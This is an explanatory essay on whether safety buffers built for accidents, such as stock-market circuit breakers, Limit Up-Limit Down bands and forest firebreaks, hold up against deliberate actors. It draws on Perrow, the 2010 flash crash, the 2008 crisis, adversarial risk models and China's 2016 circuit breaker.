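# Do safety buffers built for accidents hold against strategic actors?

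## Buffers, tight coupling and deliberate action

A safety buffer is anything that stops or slows the spread of a failure from one part of a system to another. Spare stock in a factory is a buffer because it keeps the assembly line running for a while after a supplier fails. Other examples are the wall between two compartments of a ship and a rule that pauses trading on a stock exchange when prices have fallen very fast. Engineers and regulators have mostly designed buffers for accidents, such as a broken part, a mistaken order or an unplanned panic. But some people plan around a buffer. They may hurry to act before it takes effect, trigger it on purpose, feed it false signals, or do their business where it does not apply. Financial markets are a good place to study this behavior because exchanges publish the rules of their buffers and traders have money at stake. The same problem now arises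 with AI systems that pursue goals and adapt to obstacles.

### Complexity and coupling

Much of the vocabulary comes from the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and published *Normal Accidents* in 1984. He sorted risky systems by their interactive complexity and their coupling. According to *Book Review Normal Accidents*, written for an Ohio University course, a system is interactively complex when two or more separate failures can combine in ways nobody expected. It is tightly coupled when its parts affect one another quickly and strongly, so that events move faster than the people who might step in. A "normal accident" requires both. Perrow called such accidents normal because the system's structure makes them unavoidable sooner or later, not because they happen often.

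The accident at Three Mile Island began when perhaps a cup of water leaked from some seals and probably produced a false signal that stopped two pumps in the secondary cooling system. Emergency pumps started, but valves that maintenance workers had closed two days earlier blocked the flow, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have shown that they were closed. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it, then stuck open. The light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close had been sent, so the operators believed the valve was shut. All four failures occurred within thirteen seconds. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes and released a third of the coolant.

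Buffers make a system less tightly coupled. Guillén and Suárez (2010), in *The Global Crisis of 2007–2009*, restate Perrow's test for tight coupling, which is that delay is impossible and the system has no slack, redundancy or buffer. Restoring any of these can keep a failure from spreading or give people time to work out what has gone wrong. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, made the same case for modules, which are parts of a system that can fail without causing neighbouring parts to fail.

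Buffers do much less to reduce complexity, and they can add to it. According to the publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, precautions may create new categories of accident. Three Mile Island had a literal buffer, a surge tank half full of steam that absorbed shock waves in the pipes. The tank stops working if it fills with water. When the gauge suggested that it was about to fill, the operators followed procedure and tried to protect it by cutting back the emergency water going into the core, which needed that water for cooling.

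### The parts of a buffer

A triggered buffer acts only when a measured signal crosses a threshold. It has five parts: what it measures, the threshold, what it interrupts, how long the interruption lasts, and how activity resumes. The two main American triggered buffers for stocks differ in all five. A circuit breaker pauses the whole market after a large fall, while Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) keeps each stock's price inside a moving band. The figures below come from NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), an NYSE fact sheet, the LULD Plan's website, and the *Limit Up/Down FAQ* from Cboe, another exchange operator.

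| Part | Market-wide circuit breaker | Limit Up-Limit Down |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Fall of the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close | Best quoted prices for one stock, against its average price over the last five minutes |
| Threshold | 7%, 13% and 20% | For stocks above $3: 5% in the first tier (broadly, the largest companies), 10% in the second; wider for cheaper stocks |
| What it interrupts | Trading in all stocks and in the options on them | Trades outside the band; then all trading in the stock, if quotes stay at the edge for 15 seconds |
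| How long it lasts | At least 15 minutes at 7% and 13%; the rest of the day at 20% | Five minutes, with a possible extension of five more |
| How activity resumes | Auctions that match the orders collected during the halt; after 20%, the next trading day | Auction on the stock's main exchange |

The details of these rules matter to anyone who plans around them. The 7% and 13% halts can begin only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m., and each can happen only once a day. If the index closes at 5,000, trading halts the next day if it falls to 4,650. If prices keep falling after trading reopens, it does not halt again until the index reaches 4,350, however steep the second fall is.

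LULD has a stage in between. Around a price of $25, a 5% band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $23.75, the stock enters a "limit state", and traders have 15 seconds to buy up the offers at that price or cancel them. Trading continues if they do, but if any of those offers remain, the main exchange declares a pause. According to the SEC's order in the Federal Register (2013), the band keeps out erroneous trades and prices produced by a momentary lack of buyers or sellers, while the pause makes room for "more fundamental price moves". A price that somebody has moved on purpose to reach the band fits none of the cases the rule's designers had in view.

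A standing limit is always in force and needs no trigger. Examples are caps on how large a position one trader may hold or how much of a hazardous chemical a company may keep in one place. Such a limit restricts people even on ordinary days, when nothing is going wrong and the trader would like a larger position or the factory a larger tank. A triggered buffer restricts almost nothing on those days, but it depends on a signal, which can arrive late, be wrong, or be deliberately produced. LULD's band falls between the two types because it is always on but moves with the price it restrains.

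### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

American share and futures prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. At the lowest point, about $1 trillion of market value had disappeared. The staffs of the two federal market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), that autumn.

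By their account, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. New York time. The E-Mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 that trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. A computer program fed the orders into the market at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. This rule was badly suited to that afternoon's conditions. When fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth, volume rises without any new buyers, and a program that follows volume sells faster.

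By 2:45, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the findings. Investors selling to get out of the market, including the fund, had sold about 80,000 net, while investors buying to get in had bought only about 50,000. Other traders bought the falling futures and sold SPY, an exchange-traded fund that holds the S&P 500 shares. Their trades spread the fall from Chicago to the stock exchanges in New York. In four and a half minutes, the E-Mini fell 5% and SPY fell 6%. Standing orders to buy SPY had shrunk to about 600,000 shares, a quarter of the morning's level.

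The last half second before the pause is a clear example of tight coupling. In a letter on the SEC's website, the exchange's owner, CME Group, reported that the E-Mini fell 12.75 points in about 500 milliseconds on sales of 1,100 contracts. The final 6 points of that fall took 5 milliseconds, as stop orders for about 400 contracts executed. A stop order is an instruction to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, so each one that executes can push the price down to the level that triggers the next.

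CME had a triggered buffer for this situation. According to IFM (2011), this buffer, Stop Logic, detects stop orders that would carry the price beyond the range in which the exchange lets trades stand. It then holds the market in a "reserve" state, in which traders can enter, change or cancel orders but no trade goes through. At 2:45:28 it put the E-Mini in this state for five seconds. Some of the selling pressure eased and buyers came back. The contract reopened with a best bid of 1056.50 and, as CME Group testified later that month, rallied by more than 40 points.

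It is harder to say how much of the recovery was due to the pause. CME Group (2010) credited the pause, but it was judging its own safeguard, and we can't know what would have happened without it. Still, the day's low came at the very second of the pause, which plausibly helped by breaking a chain of automatic sales and giving people and programs willing to buy time to notice the price. The effect was limited, however. Another CME Group note records that Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture kept falling after the futures had turned. NYSE slowed its own trading in the three stocks between 2:45:52 and 2:50:36, and orders went to other exchanges where there may have been fewer buyers.

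The official account explains the crash without assuming that anyone acted maliciously. CME objected to the emphasis on the fund's sale, which it put at 1.3% of the day's volume, but it also called the sale a genuine hedge, made to protect a $75 billion portfolio. Kirilenko and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, concluded from the trading records that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash and had traded much as they had on the days before. In 2015, however, US prosecutors charged a London trader with spoofing the E-Mini that day, that is, placing orders he meant to cancel. The case still shows the five-second pause at its best, because the danger was a mechanical chain of sales, which the pause broke.

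### The dispute over 2008

The financial crisis of 2008 at first looks like a larger case of the same thing, and several scholars applied Perrow's theory to it. American lenders had made mortgages to people who could not repay them, and banks had turned the mortgages into securities and sold them around the world. When the borrowers defaulted, the losses spread far beyond the loans themselves. Palmer and Maher (2010), in *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown*, treated the unusually high mortgage defaults as the failed component that brought down a complex and tightly coupled sector. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Innovating Our Way to a Meltdown* changed one element of the theory by arguing that no component had to fail. In its account, one group invented subprime mortgages, while others found ways to lend people the down payment, turn the loans into securities and price the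 securities. Each group was trying to do its job better, but their inventions interacted in a way that nobody had foreseen.

Guillén and Suárez gave the fullest version of this argument. They argued that the financial system had become more complex, with derivatives that few people understood and specialist divisions that worked far from head office, and that it had also become more tightly coupled. They concluded that the United States should accept the complexity but loosen the coupling.

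Perrow (2010), in *The meltdown was not an accident*, agreed that the financial system was complex and tightly coupled but denied that this had caused the 2008 crisis. He argued that the cause was the conduct of people who knew what risks they were imposing on their firms, their clients and the public. In his view, complexity and coupling had made deception easier and the damage wider. His 2012 essay gave the criterion behind this argument, that a normal accident is one where "everyone tries very hard to play safe" and the system still fails. By that standard, even Chernobyl and Fukushima were not normal accidents, since managers had not played safe. Before 2008, government agencies, investors and the firms' own risk assessors had been giving warnings for years, and Goldman Sachs was betting against loans that it was selling to its clients.

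The two sides are partly applying different tests. Guillén and Suárez ask what the system was like, while Perrow asks what the people in it knew, so a crisis can pass the first test and fail the second. They also disagree about how much the bankers understood. Guillén and Suárez report that firms which copied the new products often misjudged the risks, and that most holders of the repackaged debt turned out to be heavily indebted financial institutions. Bankers who fully understood the risks would have been unlikely to let their own firms hold so much of this debt. Perrow's answer is that the individuals were serving themselves and knew that their firms might suffer for it. The bonuses tied to revenue, which Guillén and Suárez also describe, make that believable. Probably some bankers misjudged the risks and others knowingly put their firms in danger.

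Perrow does not have to be right about all of them for the point to bear on buffers. Guillén and Suárez themselves describe "ratings arbitrage", in which issuers looked for loopholes in the rating agencies' computer models so as to get the best grade for a given return. The rating was a safeguard for the buyer, and here it became something to work around. Perrow's own example is larger. After the Depression the United States had forced commercial and investment banking apart, which gave the system a degree of modularity, a standing buffer in all but name. In 1999 the law allowed them back under one roof. If finance is to be less tightly coupled, as Guillén and Suárez recommend, the new separations will have to survive people who profit from removing them. (Perrow had by then taken up deliberate disasters, terrorist attacks among them, in *The Next Catastrophe*.)

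### Accident, self-protection and exploitation

Algorithmic trading fits Perrow's theory better than mortgage finance does. For *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, Min and Borch (2022) drew on 189 interviews at 141 institutions, most of them at firms that specialise in such trading, and on fieldwork at one London firm, Tyler Capital. They found the market complex because the United States has thirteen national stock exchanges, more than forty other trading venues, and a great many firms whose programs follow different strategies and respond to one another. They also found it tightly coupled, since the fastest programs respond to a change in the list of waiting orders within millionths of a second.

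Min and Borch's most useful finding is that a buffer around one firm can tighten the coupling for everybody else, even when firms behave well. On 6 May 2010, NYSE's public price data ran more than 20 seconds late, on average, for several stocks, while the direct feeds that trading firms buy were only about 0.008 seconds late. Many firms compare the two as a check. When the two didn't match, their programs stopped trading, as designed, and the market lost buyers when it needed them most. The CFTC and SEC staffs thought these pauses had not played a dominant role, but later researchers whom Min and Borch cite think the staffs underrated them. Stop orders work in a similar way. Each one limits its owner's loss, but together they can sell very quickly, as they did that afternoon with 400 contracts in 5 milliseconds.

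Tyler Capital is a milder example. In February 2017 a ship's anchor cut both of the transatlantic cables the firm used to monitor its trading system in Illinois. The system was running normally and a slower way to monitor it was available, but within half an hour the firm had cancelled its orders and left the market. That was careful, and harmless on a quiet day. Min and Borch would like firms that have committed to quoting prices to stay when markets turn rough. They report that the London Stock Exchange's standard agreement for derivatives requires firms to be present for only half of a normal trading day.

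A buffer may have to deal with three kinds of situation. The first is failure without intent. In August 2012, dormant code at the trading firm Knight Capital became active and sent out millions of erroneous orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The second is self-protection that harms others, as when firms withdrew in 2010. They acted deliberately but did not intend the harm, and would have preferred a calmer market. The third is deliberate exploitation, in which the actor gains from the harm or from the way the safeguard itself works, as did the issuers who searched for weaknesses in the rating models.

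Perrow's theory has little to offer on the third situation. Min and Borch observe that the systems he studied mostly have natural surroundings, such as bad weather for ships and falling rocks for miners. His main exception is the military system that watches for missile attacks, whose surroundings include an enemy who is also watching. They regard automated markets as an intensified form of that case, because every firm knows that its competitors are studying it. The three situations can be hard to tell apart from the outside. A large sale just above the price at which trading will halt may look the same to the exchange's computer whether it comes from a faulty program, an investor afraid of being locked in, or somebody who wants the halt to happen.

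## Why protection against chance can fail against choice

The arithmetic behind a safeguard depends on whether a dangerous order comes from a faulty program or from somebody who wants a halt. Engineers often put several barriers in a row and estimate how likely they are to all fail at once. Suppose three barriers stand between a hazard and the public, and each is down on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, meaning one barrier's failure doesn't change the others' chance of failing, the chance that all three are down on a given day is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. That is about once in 2,700 years.

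### When the product stops applying

This multiplication is a special case of a longer formula. The chance that all three barriers fail is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, times the chance that the third fails given that both others have. The last two figures are 1% only if the failures are independent. The calculation also assumes that the timing of the hazard is unrelated to the state of the barriers. An opponent can violate either assumption, or avoid the barriers, even if every 1% figure is correct.

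An intruder who can see when a barrier is down and can hide in the space behind it can pass the barriers one at a time. On average, the first will be down after about 100 days, the second about 100 days later, and the third about 100 days after that. The intruder gets through in about 300 days instead of a million, although the barriers are still independent and each still works 99% of the time. An intruder with nowhere to hide has to pass all three on the same day, and so still waits a million days on average. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe the general case, an attacker who strikes only when the chance of success reaches some level. More patient attackers wait for a higher chance, so a larger share of their attacks succeed.

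The opponent may also find a single cause that would make all three barriers fail. Suppose they share a power supply that fails one day in a thousand. All three are then down about one day in a thousand, a thousand times as often as multiplying their separate failure rates would give. Engineers look for such causes because they matter in accidents too. During the flash crash, for example, late price data stopped many firms' programs. AI safeguards built on one model may likewise share a weakness. But an opponent who has found the power cable can cut it on any day, rather than only on the one day in a thousand when the supply would fail by accident.

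The third possibility is a path around the barriers. If the site has an unguarded side entrance, making each barrier ten times as reliable reduces the chance of all three failing to one in a billion but doesn't stop anyone from using the entrance. When the NYSE slowed its trading in Procter & Gamble during the flash crash, orders went to other exchanges without anyone having to plan it.

### Expected loss and worst-case loss

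A defender with a limited budget who is guarding against chance usually minimises the expected loss, which is the probability of each event times the loss it would cause, added up over all the events. If an opponent can see the defences and pick the target, the defender should instead minimise the worst-case loss, which is the largest loss the opponent could cause. This calculation doesn't use probabilities because the opponent chooses what happens.

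*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) works out how best to divide a single budget among several sites, both against chance and against an opponent. It assumes that each unit of spending reduces the loss at a site by a fixed amount. Against chance, the best policy concentrates the money on the sites where it achieves the most. Against an opponent, the best policy spreads the money to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing a budget proportionally.

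An invented example with two sites shows how much the answers can differ. An accident strikes site A with probability 0.9 and site B with probability 0.1. The loss from a strike is 100 at an unprotected site and 10 at a site that receives the whole budget, falling linearly in between. If a share *s* of the budget goes to A and the rest to B, the loss is 100 − 90*s* from a strike on A and 10 + 90*s* from a strike on B. The expected loss is therefore 0.9 × (100 − 90*s*) + 0.1 × (10 + 90*s*) = 91 − 72*s*.

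| Share of budget on A | Loss from a strike on A | Loss from a strike on B | Expected loss under chance | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 19 | 100 |
| 90% | 19 | 91 | 26.2 | 91 |
| 50% | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

Spending everything on A is best against chance, with an expected loss of 19, but an opponent would strike B and cause a loss of 100. Dividing the money in proportion to the odds, 90% to A and 10% to B, does little better against an opponent. An even split limits the loss to 55 whichever site the opponent chooses, and no other division has a lower worst-case loss.

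If there is no opponent, the even split raises the expected loss per strike from 19 to 55. Whether the protection is worth this extra loss depends on how likely an opponent is. If the next strike comes from an opponent with probability *q* and from chance otherwise, the even split is better once *q* exceeds 4/9, or about 44%, the point at which B is as likely a target as A. Below that, the defender does better to spend everything on A.

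Secrecy would not help in this example. If the defender tossed a coin to decide whether to put the whole budget on A or B, and hid the result, the opponent would still inflict 55 on average. *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting* (Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, 2012) studies more general problems of this kind, with several resources and sites, as games in which one side's loss is the other's gain.

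Much of the increase in expected loss from splitting the budget comes from assuming that losses fall in a straight line as spending rises. The first part of a budget often achieves the most. If half the budget cut the loss at a site from 100 to 20, and the whole budget cut it to 10, an even split would give a loss of 20 at either site. Concentrating on A would still give an expected loss of 19. Protecting against the opponent would then add 1 to the expected loss instead of 36, and hardly anyone would refuse that. So a defender needs to know how quickly the benefit of extra spending falls off, as well as how likely an attack is.

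### Probabilities that depend on the defence

One reply is that an opponent's choice is an uncertain event like any other, so experts can estimate its probability and expected loss is still the right guide. *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) defended this approach for terrorism. A committee of the US National Research Council had objected that terrorists adapt, which makes it hard to assign probabilities to their attacks. Brown and Cox went further, arguing that estimating the probability of an attack can change that probability.

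Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work. That leaves the middle one, so the attacks the experts called most likely now have a probability of zero. A less confident attacker might instead copy the defender's list of the attacks most likely to succeed and try the first. A list in random order would then have predicted the attack just as well, because the attacker would have tried whichever attack came first.

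Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker can do research. Another of Brown and Cox's examples could describe two ports, where an attack has a 60% chance of success at one and a 30% chance at the other. A successful attack on an undefended port kills a million people. The defender can cut the death toll to 100,000 at one port, or to 200,000 at both.

If the attacker knows no more than the defender, the attack will come at the easier port. Heavy protection there is then the right choice, with 60,000 expected deaths compared with 120,000 if the budget is split. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on the easier port would work, there is a 40% chance that it would not and that the attacker will turn to the other port. Splitting the budget is then better, saving an expected 576,000 lives compared with 540,000 for heavy protection at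 the easier port. The defender's estimates of 60% and 30% were correct, but they didn't account for how much the attacker could learn before choosing.

### Random failure and targeted removal in networks

The layout of a system can favour an opponent, just as a budget can. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, every node had roughly the same number of links. In the other, known as a scale-free network, most nodes had few links and a few hubs had very many. The researchers removed nodes from both, first at random and then starting with the best connected, and measured the average number of steps on the shortest path between two remaining nodes.

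Randomly removing 5% of the nodes left the average path length in the scale-free network unchanged, because most of those nodes had few links and so few routes ran through them. Removing the 5% with the most links, the hubs, doubled the average path length. The even network had no hubs, so it made almost no difference whether nodes were removed at random or by number of links, but its paths grew longer with every loss, including random ones. The scale-free network's dependence on hubs therefore explains both its tolerance of random failures and its vulnerability to deliberate attack.

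The break-up points show the same contrast. Under targeted removal, the scale-free network fell into small pieces once about 18% of its nodes had gone, against about 28% for the even network. Under random removal, the scale-free network shrank slowly and did not collapse in this way. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, randomly removing 2.5% of them had no effect on the average path, while targeted removal of the same share more than tripled it. The Internet map broke up when about 3% of its nodes had been removed, starting with the best-connected, and a sample of 325,729 web pages did so at 6.7%. *Nature* published a one-page *Erratum* to the study in 2001, so anyone who needs the exact thresholds should check them against it.

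The pattern also appears in ecology. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a later review, reports that networks of species would fragment only after losing about 95% of their species at random, but after losing about 20% if the best-connected species went first.

### Firebreaks placed for expected sparks

In the network study, the weakness came from how the links were distributed. A weakness can also come from careful design against the wrong hazard. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle modelled a forest as a grid of 32 by 32 cells, each planted with a tree or left empty. A spark lands on the grid, more often in some places than in others. If it lands on a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of the grid still covered with trees afterwards.

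The designer wants the highest yield and knows where sparks usually land. One of Carlson and Doyle's methods starts with an empty grid and adds trees one at a time, each where it raises the expected yield most. This produced yields above 0.9. The resulting forest had many firebreaks dividing it into small patches where sparks were common, and large unbroken patches where they were rare. Every empty cell means one less tree, so a firebreak where sparks are rare looks like a waste.

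In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) calculated that the best patch size in two dimensions is proportional to the probability of a spark raised to the power of −2/3. Where sparks are a thousand times rarer, the best patch is a hundred times larger. An arsonist who can see the forest would therefore start fires in the places the designer considered safest. The layout can also fail without an arsonist. Carlson and Doyle found that large fires become more common than small ones if a forest laid out for one concentrated pattern of sparks is exposed to sparks that can land anywhere. A single tree growing in a firebreak can let the fire through.

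Limiting the largest fires can require only a small reduction in yield. Newman and colleagues made their designer strongly averse to large losses and tested the result on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. The average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with even stronger aversion, and fires that burned the whole forest disappeared. They expected such a forest to cope better with a change in the pattern of sparks too, because its largest patches are smaller, but they did not test this. They also warned that the reduction could be larger in other models. It is much larger in the two-site example with its straight line.

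Even protection that requires little sacrifice can disappear if people judge it over too short a period. In *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002) let 1,000 small forests compete and reproduce with mutations. They scored one group, the "hares", on how each forest survived a single recent spark, and the other, the "tortoises", on the average over all possible sparks. The hares lost their firebreaks in the corner where sparks were rare, grew more trees and crowded out the tortoises. Then a spark landed in that corner and killed nearly all the hares. A firm that drops its protection against rare events can likewise look better than its rivals for years, but an opponent can cause such an event deliberately.

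Dividing control of the forest among several owners can also make it less dependent on where the sparks land. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues, 2011) models a forest divided into square plots, with each owner planting trees to suit himself. Owners built firebreaks around their own plots because they couldn't rely on their neighbours, so the breaks were spread much more evenly than a single planner's. When the centre of the lightning moved to a random place, forests with between 16 and 1,024 owners lost less of their value than the planner's forest. With fewer than 256 owners, the forest also did nearly as well as the planner's under the original lightning.

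This result did not hold when thousands of owners each held a tiny plot. A firebreak took up too much of a plot to be worthwhile, and each owner ignored the danger his trees posed to the others. If planting was free, the value of the whole forest fell almost to zero. Large fires also became more common as the number of owners grew. Still, a firebreak between neighbouring plots works no matter who or what starts the fire, which fits the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's view that intent need not change the design.

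### What real opponents lack

Carlson and Doyle say that their model does not realistically represent any particular system, and its sparks are always random. Models that include an opponent tend to make that opponent too strong. Worst-case loss assumes an attacker who sees every defence, can reach every target and needs no resources to strike. The network study assumes that the attacker has an accurate map and that a major hub is as easy to remove as a minor node, although the owners of a hub have good reason to guard it. A government that took the worst case literally might spend its whole security budget on smallpox, even if no likely attacker could get hold of the virus.

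Brown and Cox propose a compromise for opponents whose knowledge and reach are uncertain. The defender lists the attack probabilities consistent with what is known, finds each defence's highest expected loss across that list, and picks the defence for which that loss is lowest. In the two-site example, suppose B is hard to reach and the defender is confident that no more than 40% of strikes will land there. Spending everything on A then gives an expected loss of at most 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46, which is lower than the 55 from an even split. Without that 40% limit, the even split is best again.

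In their figures for the ports, a better-informed attacker succeeds more often, although they also suggest that such an attacker may be less dangerous because research rules out attacks that would have failed. The attacker succeeds 60% of the time without research, and 72% with research into the easier port or into both. Researching both ports does reduce the number of attempts, but only by removing those that would have failed anyway.

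Budgets matter too, because an opponent may have to choose between one large attack and several small ones, or may spend less on attacking as the defence improves. Zhuang and Bier (2007) allow for this in a model of a country defending against both terrorism and natural disasters, where only the terrorists adjust their effort.

Fear of punishment can change the result even more. Suppose that the opponent in the two-site example gains whatever the defender loses, and expects a punishment worth 60 for any strike. If the defender spends the whole budget on A, a strike on B still brings a net gain of 40. If the defender splits the budget evenly, a strike on either site gains 55, which is less than the punishment, so a rational opponent does not attack. The same spending that limits the damage from an attack can therefore prevent the attack. Brown and Cox point out that deterrence has no place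 in calculations about accidents, because failing equipment does not respond to the threat of punishment.

Traders who plan around a market's buffers face fewer of these limits than most opponents. The rules are public, and anyone can watch how close the price is to a threshold. Moving a large market takes a lot of money, but entering and cancelling an order may cost very little. Punishment is possible but can be slow. The spoofing charges over the flash crash came five years after it.

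## Trading ahead of a known halt

An investor can help cause a trading halt without wanting one or profiting from it. The investor only needs to know the published threshold and not want to be left with shares that nobody can sell. As a price nears a halt or limit, it tends to move towards it faster, because people trade before the rule stops them. Economists call this the "magnet effect". It is the most innocent way of planning around a buffer, since it involves no deception and no attempt to profit by pushing the price to its limit, as a large investor might.

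### How early selling feeds on itself

Suppose an exchange closes for the day once its index falls 7%. Bad news has taken the index down 5%, and no more news arrives. Seven funds own shares and may need cash before tomorrow. The most nervous fund sells when the halt is 2 percentage points away. The other six sell one at a time, when it is 1.7, 1.4, 1.1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 points away. Each sale lowers the index by 0.3 points.

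When the index is down 5%, the first fund sells. The index is now down 5.3%, 1.7 points from the 7% halt, so the second fund sells. That takes the decline to 5.6%, so the third sells. The seventh sale takes it to 7.1%, and trading halts. None of the funds learned anything new about the companies whose shares they sold. Without the threshold, the decline would have stayed at 5%.

A small increase in the number of buyers would have prevented all this. If each sale had lowered the index by only 0.2 points, the first would have left it 1.8 points from the halt, the second fund would have kept its shares, and the selling would have stopped. The stop orders of May 2010 set one another off in a similar way, but their owners had chosen the prices at which they would sell, whereas here the exchange's own safeguard gives people the reason to sell.

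### Subrahmanyam's model of early trading

Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) gave one of the first formal accounts of the problem. In its single-market model, some people have to trade for reasons unrelated to the price, as a fund does when its investors want their money back. The prospect of a halt leads them to trade earlier than would otherwise be best for them, when fewer others are ready to take the other side, so the price moves further. A rule meant to calm the market can therefore make prices more variable, even on days when no halt occurs.

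A simple calculation (not his own) shows the choice such a seller faces. A fund must sell 100 lots of a share, some now and the rest this afternoon. Each lot sold in one go lowers the price by one cent, and the price recovers before the afternoon. If a halt comes first, with probability *p*, the fund cannot sell the rest, and getting stuck costs it $4 a share. If it sells *x* lots now, its expected cost is

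0.01*x*² + (1 − *p*) × 0.01(100 − *x*)² + 4*p*(100 − *x*).

With no chance of a halt, the fund minimizes its cost by selling 50 lots now and 50 later. If the chance is 20%, it should sell about 67 now, and at 50% it should sell all 100. The immediate price drop grows from 50 cents to 67 cents and then to a dollar. If that drop also makes a halt more likely, the next seller has reason to sell more immediately.

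The result depends on how much traders lose when a halt stops them from trading, and the calculation takes that loss as given. Subrahmanyam likewise assumes that sellers need to trade, without explaining why. Later researchers asked why a market closure would hurt traders so much if they can buy, sell and borrow freely until it happens.

### The equilibrium model of Chen and colleagues

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) answers this with a model in which prices, borrowing and the chance of a halt all depend on one another. The model is easiest to follow in an earlier draft with the same title by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017). In that draft, two groups of investors disagree about how fast a stock's final dividend will grow. They have the same information and trade continuously at no cost. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more stock. If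 the price falls by a set percentage, the stock market closes for the rest of the day.

An investor who owes money when the market closes cannot sell if the news gets worse, and could end up owing more than he owns. Optimists therefore stop borrowing by the time it closes. Pessimists cannot safely bet against the stock either, and with nobody to lend to, they have to keep all their wealth in it. They will do that only at a price they consider fair, so the price at closure has to match their valuation, however few of them there are.

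Suppose the optimists think the stock is worth 100 and own 90% of the wealth, while the pessimists think it is worth 98. In an open market, the draft's formula weights the two valuations by wealth and gives a price of about 99.80. At closure the price falls to the pessimists' 98. Investors expect this drop, so the optimists reduce their borrowing and sell stock beforehand, which lowers the price and brings the closure nearer. The draft calls this a kind of "self-predatory" trading. The effect on volatility is stronger when the pessimists own less, because the open-market price is then further above their valuation.

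The draft gives figures for a stock whose underlying value has a daily volatility of 3%, with trading halted after a 5% fall. Without the halt rule, the volatility of the price never rises much above 3.2%. With the rule, it reaches 6% if the price hits the threshold a quarter of the way through the day, and 4.5% if it hits it three-quarters of the way through. The effect on the price is smaller, at most 1.2% early in the day and 0.3% late. An early halt does more harm because investors have to hold their positions for longer.

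In this model, the magnet effect is the probability that the price reaches the threshold within a given time with the rule, minus the probability without it. This difference is negligible far from the threshold, grows as the price approaches, and disappears right at the threshold, because the price is then almost certain to reach it either way. A regulator who sets the threshold using data from years without a circuit breaker will therefore expect too few halts, and may choose a threshold that is too tight. Brown and Cox similarly argued that defending against terrorism changes the probabilities on which the defence was based.

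Chen and colleagues tested the predictions on transactions in E-Mini futures between 2013 and 2020. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* explains that they measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold, which also gave them data on days without a halt. As the market approached the threshold, trading volume rose, volatility rose at an increasing rate, and further falls became more likely. These results fit the model, but a market close to its threshold has usually just had bad news, which can have the same effects.

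The model does not imply that exchanges should abolish halts. A tighter threshold makes very large price swings within a day less common, though it makes moderate swings more common. A halt also prevents some investors from losing more money on mistaken beliefs. The 2017 draft concluded that a breaker lowers welfare because it stops people from sharing risk. The published version concludes that a breaker can make people worse off overall if they trade mainly to share risk, but better off if much of the trading is irrational speculation.

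### China's four-day circuit breaker

After China's stock market fell sharply in 2015, the country's securities regulator introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in response, which took effect on 4 January 2016. The breaker followed the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A fall of 5% from the previous day's close stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% closed the market for the day.

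The index reached both thresholds on the first day. Trading resumed at about 1:28 p.m. after the first halt, and the market closed for the day six or seven minutes later. On 7 January, the index had fallen 5% by 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the market opened. Trading resumed at 9:57 and lasted about three minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that day, after it had been in force for four trading days.

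The magnet effect is an obvious possible explanation for the speed of the second falls. After the first halt, the market reopened only two percentage points from a closure that would last until the next day. The first two American thresholds are six percentage points apart, and neither closes the market for the day. According to Vereckey, Chen's explanation is that the Chinese thresholds were too tight for such a volatile market. *Market Behaviors under the Stock Index Circuit Breaker using an Agent-based Approach* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) supports this explanation with a simulation. When the threshold was tight, or traders paid more attention to the index, traders who had previously behaved differently began to behave alike, and halts became more frequent. In Perrow's terms, the buffer tightened the coupling between traders that it was meant to loosen.

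But investors had other reasons to sell. Manufacturing figures were weak, the currency was falling, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was due to expire. Orders may also have piled up during the 15-minute halts, and a burst of delayed selling could look like a rush to beat the next threshold. Prices recovered only weakly on 5 and 6 January. They might have rebounded more strongly if fear of a halt had been the main cause of the first day's fall, although the rule was still in force and investors could have feared another halt.

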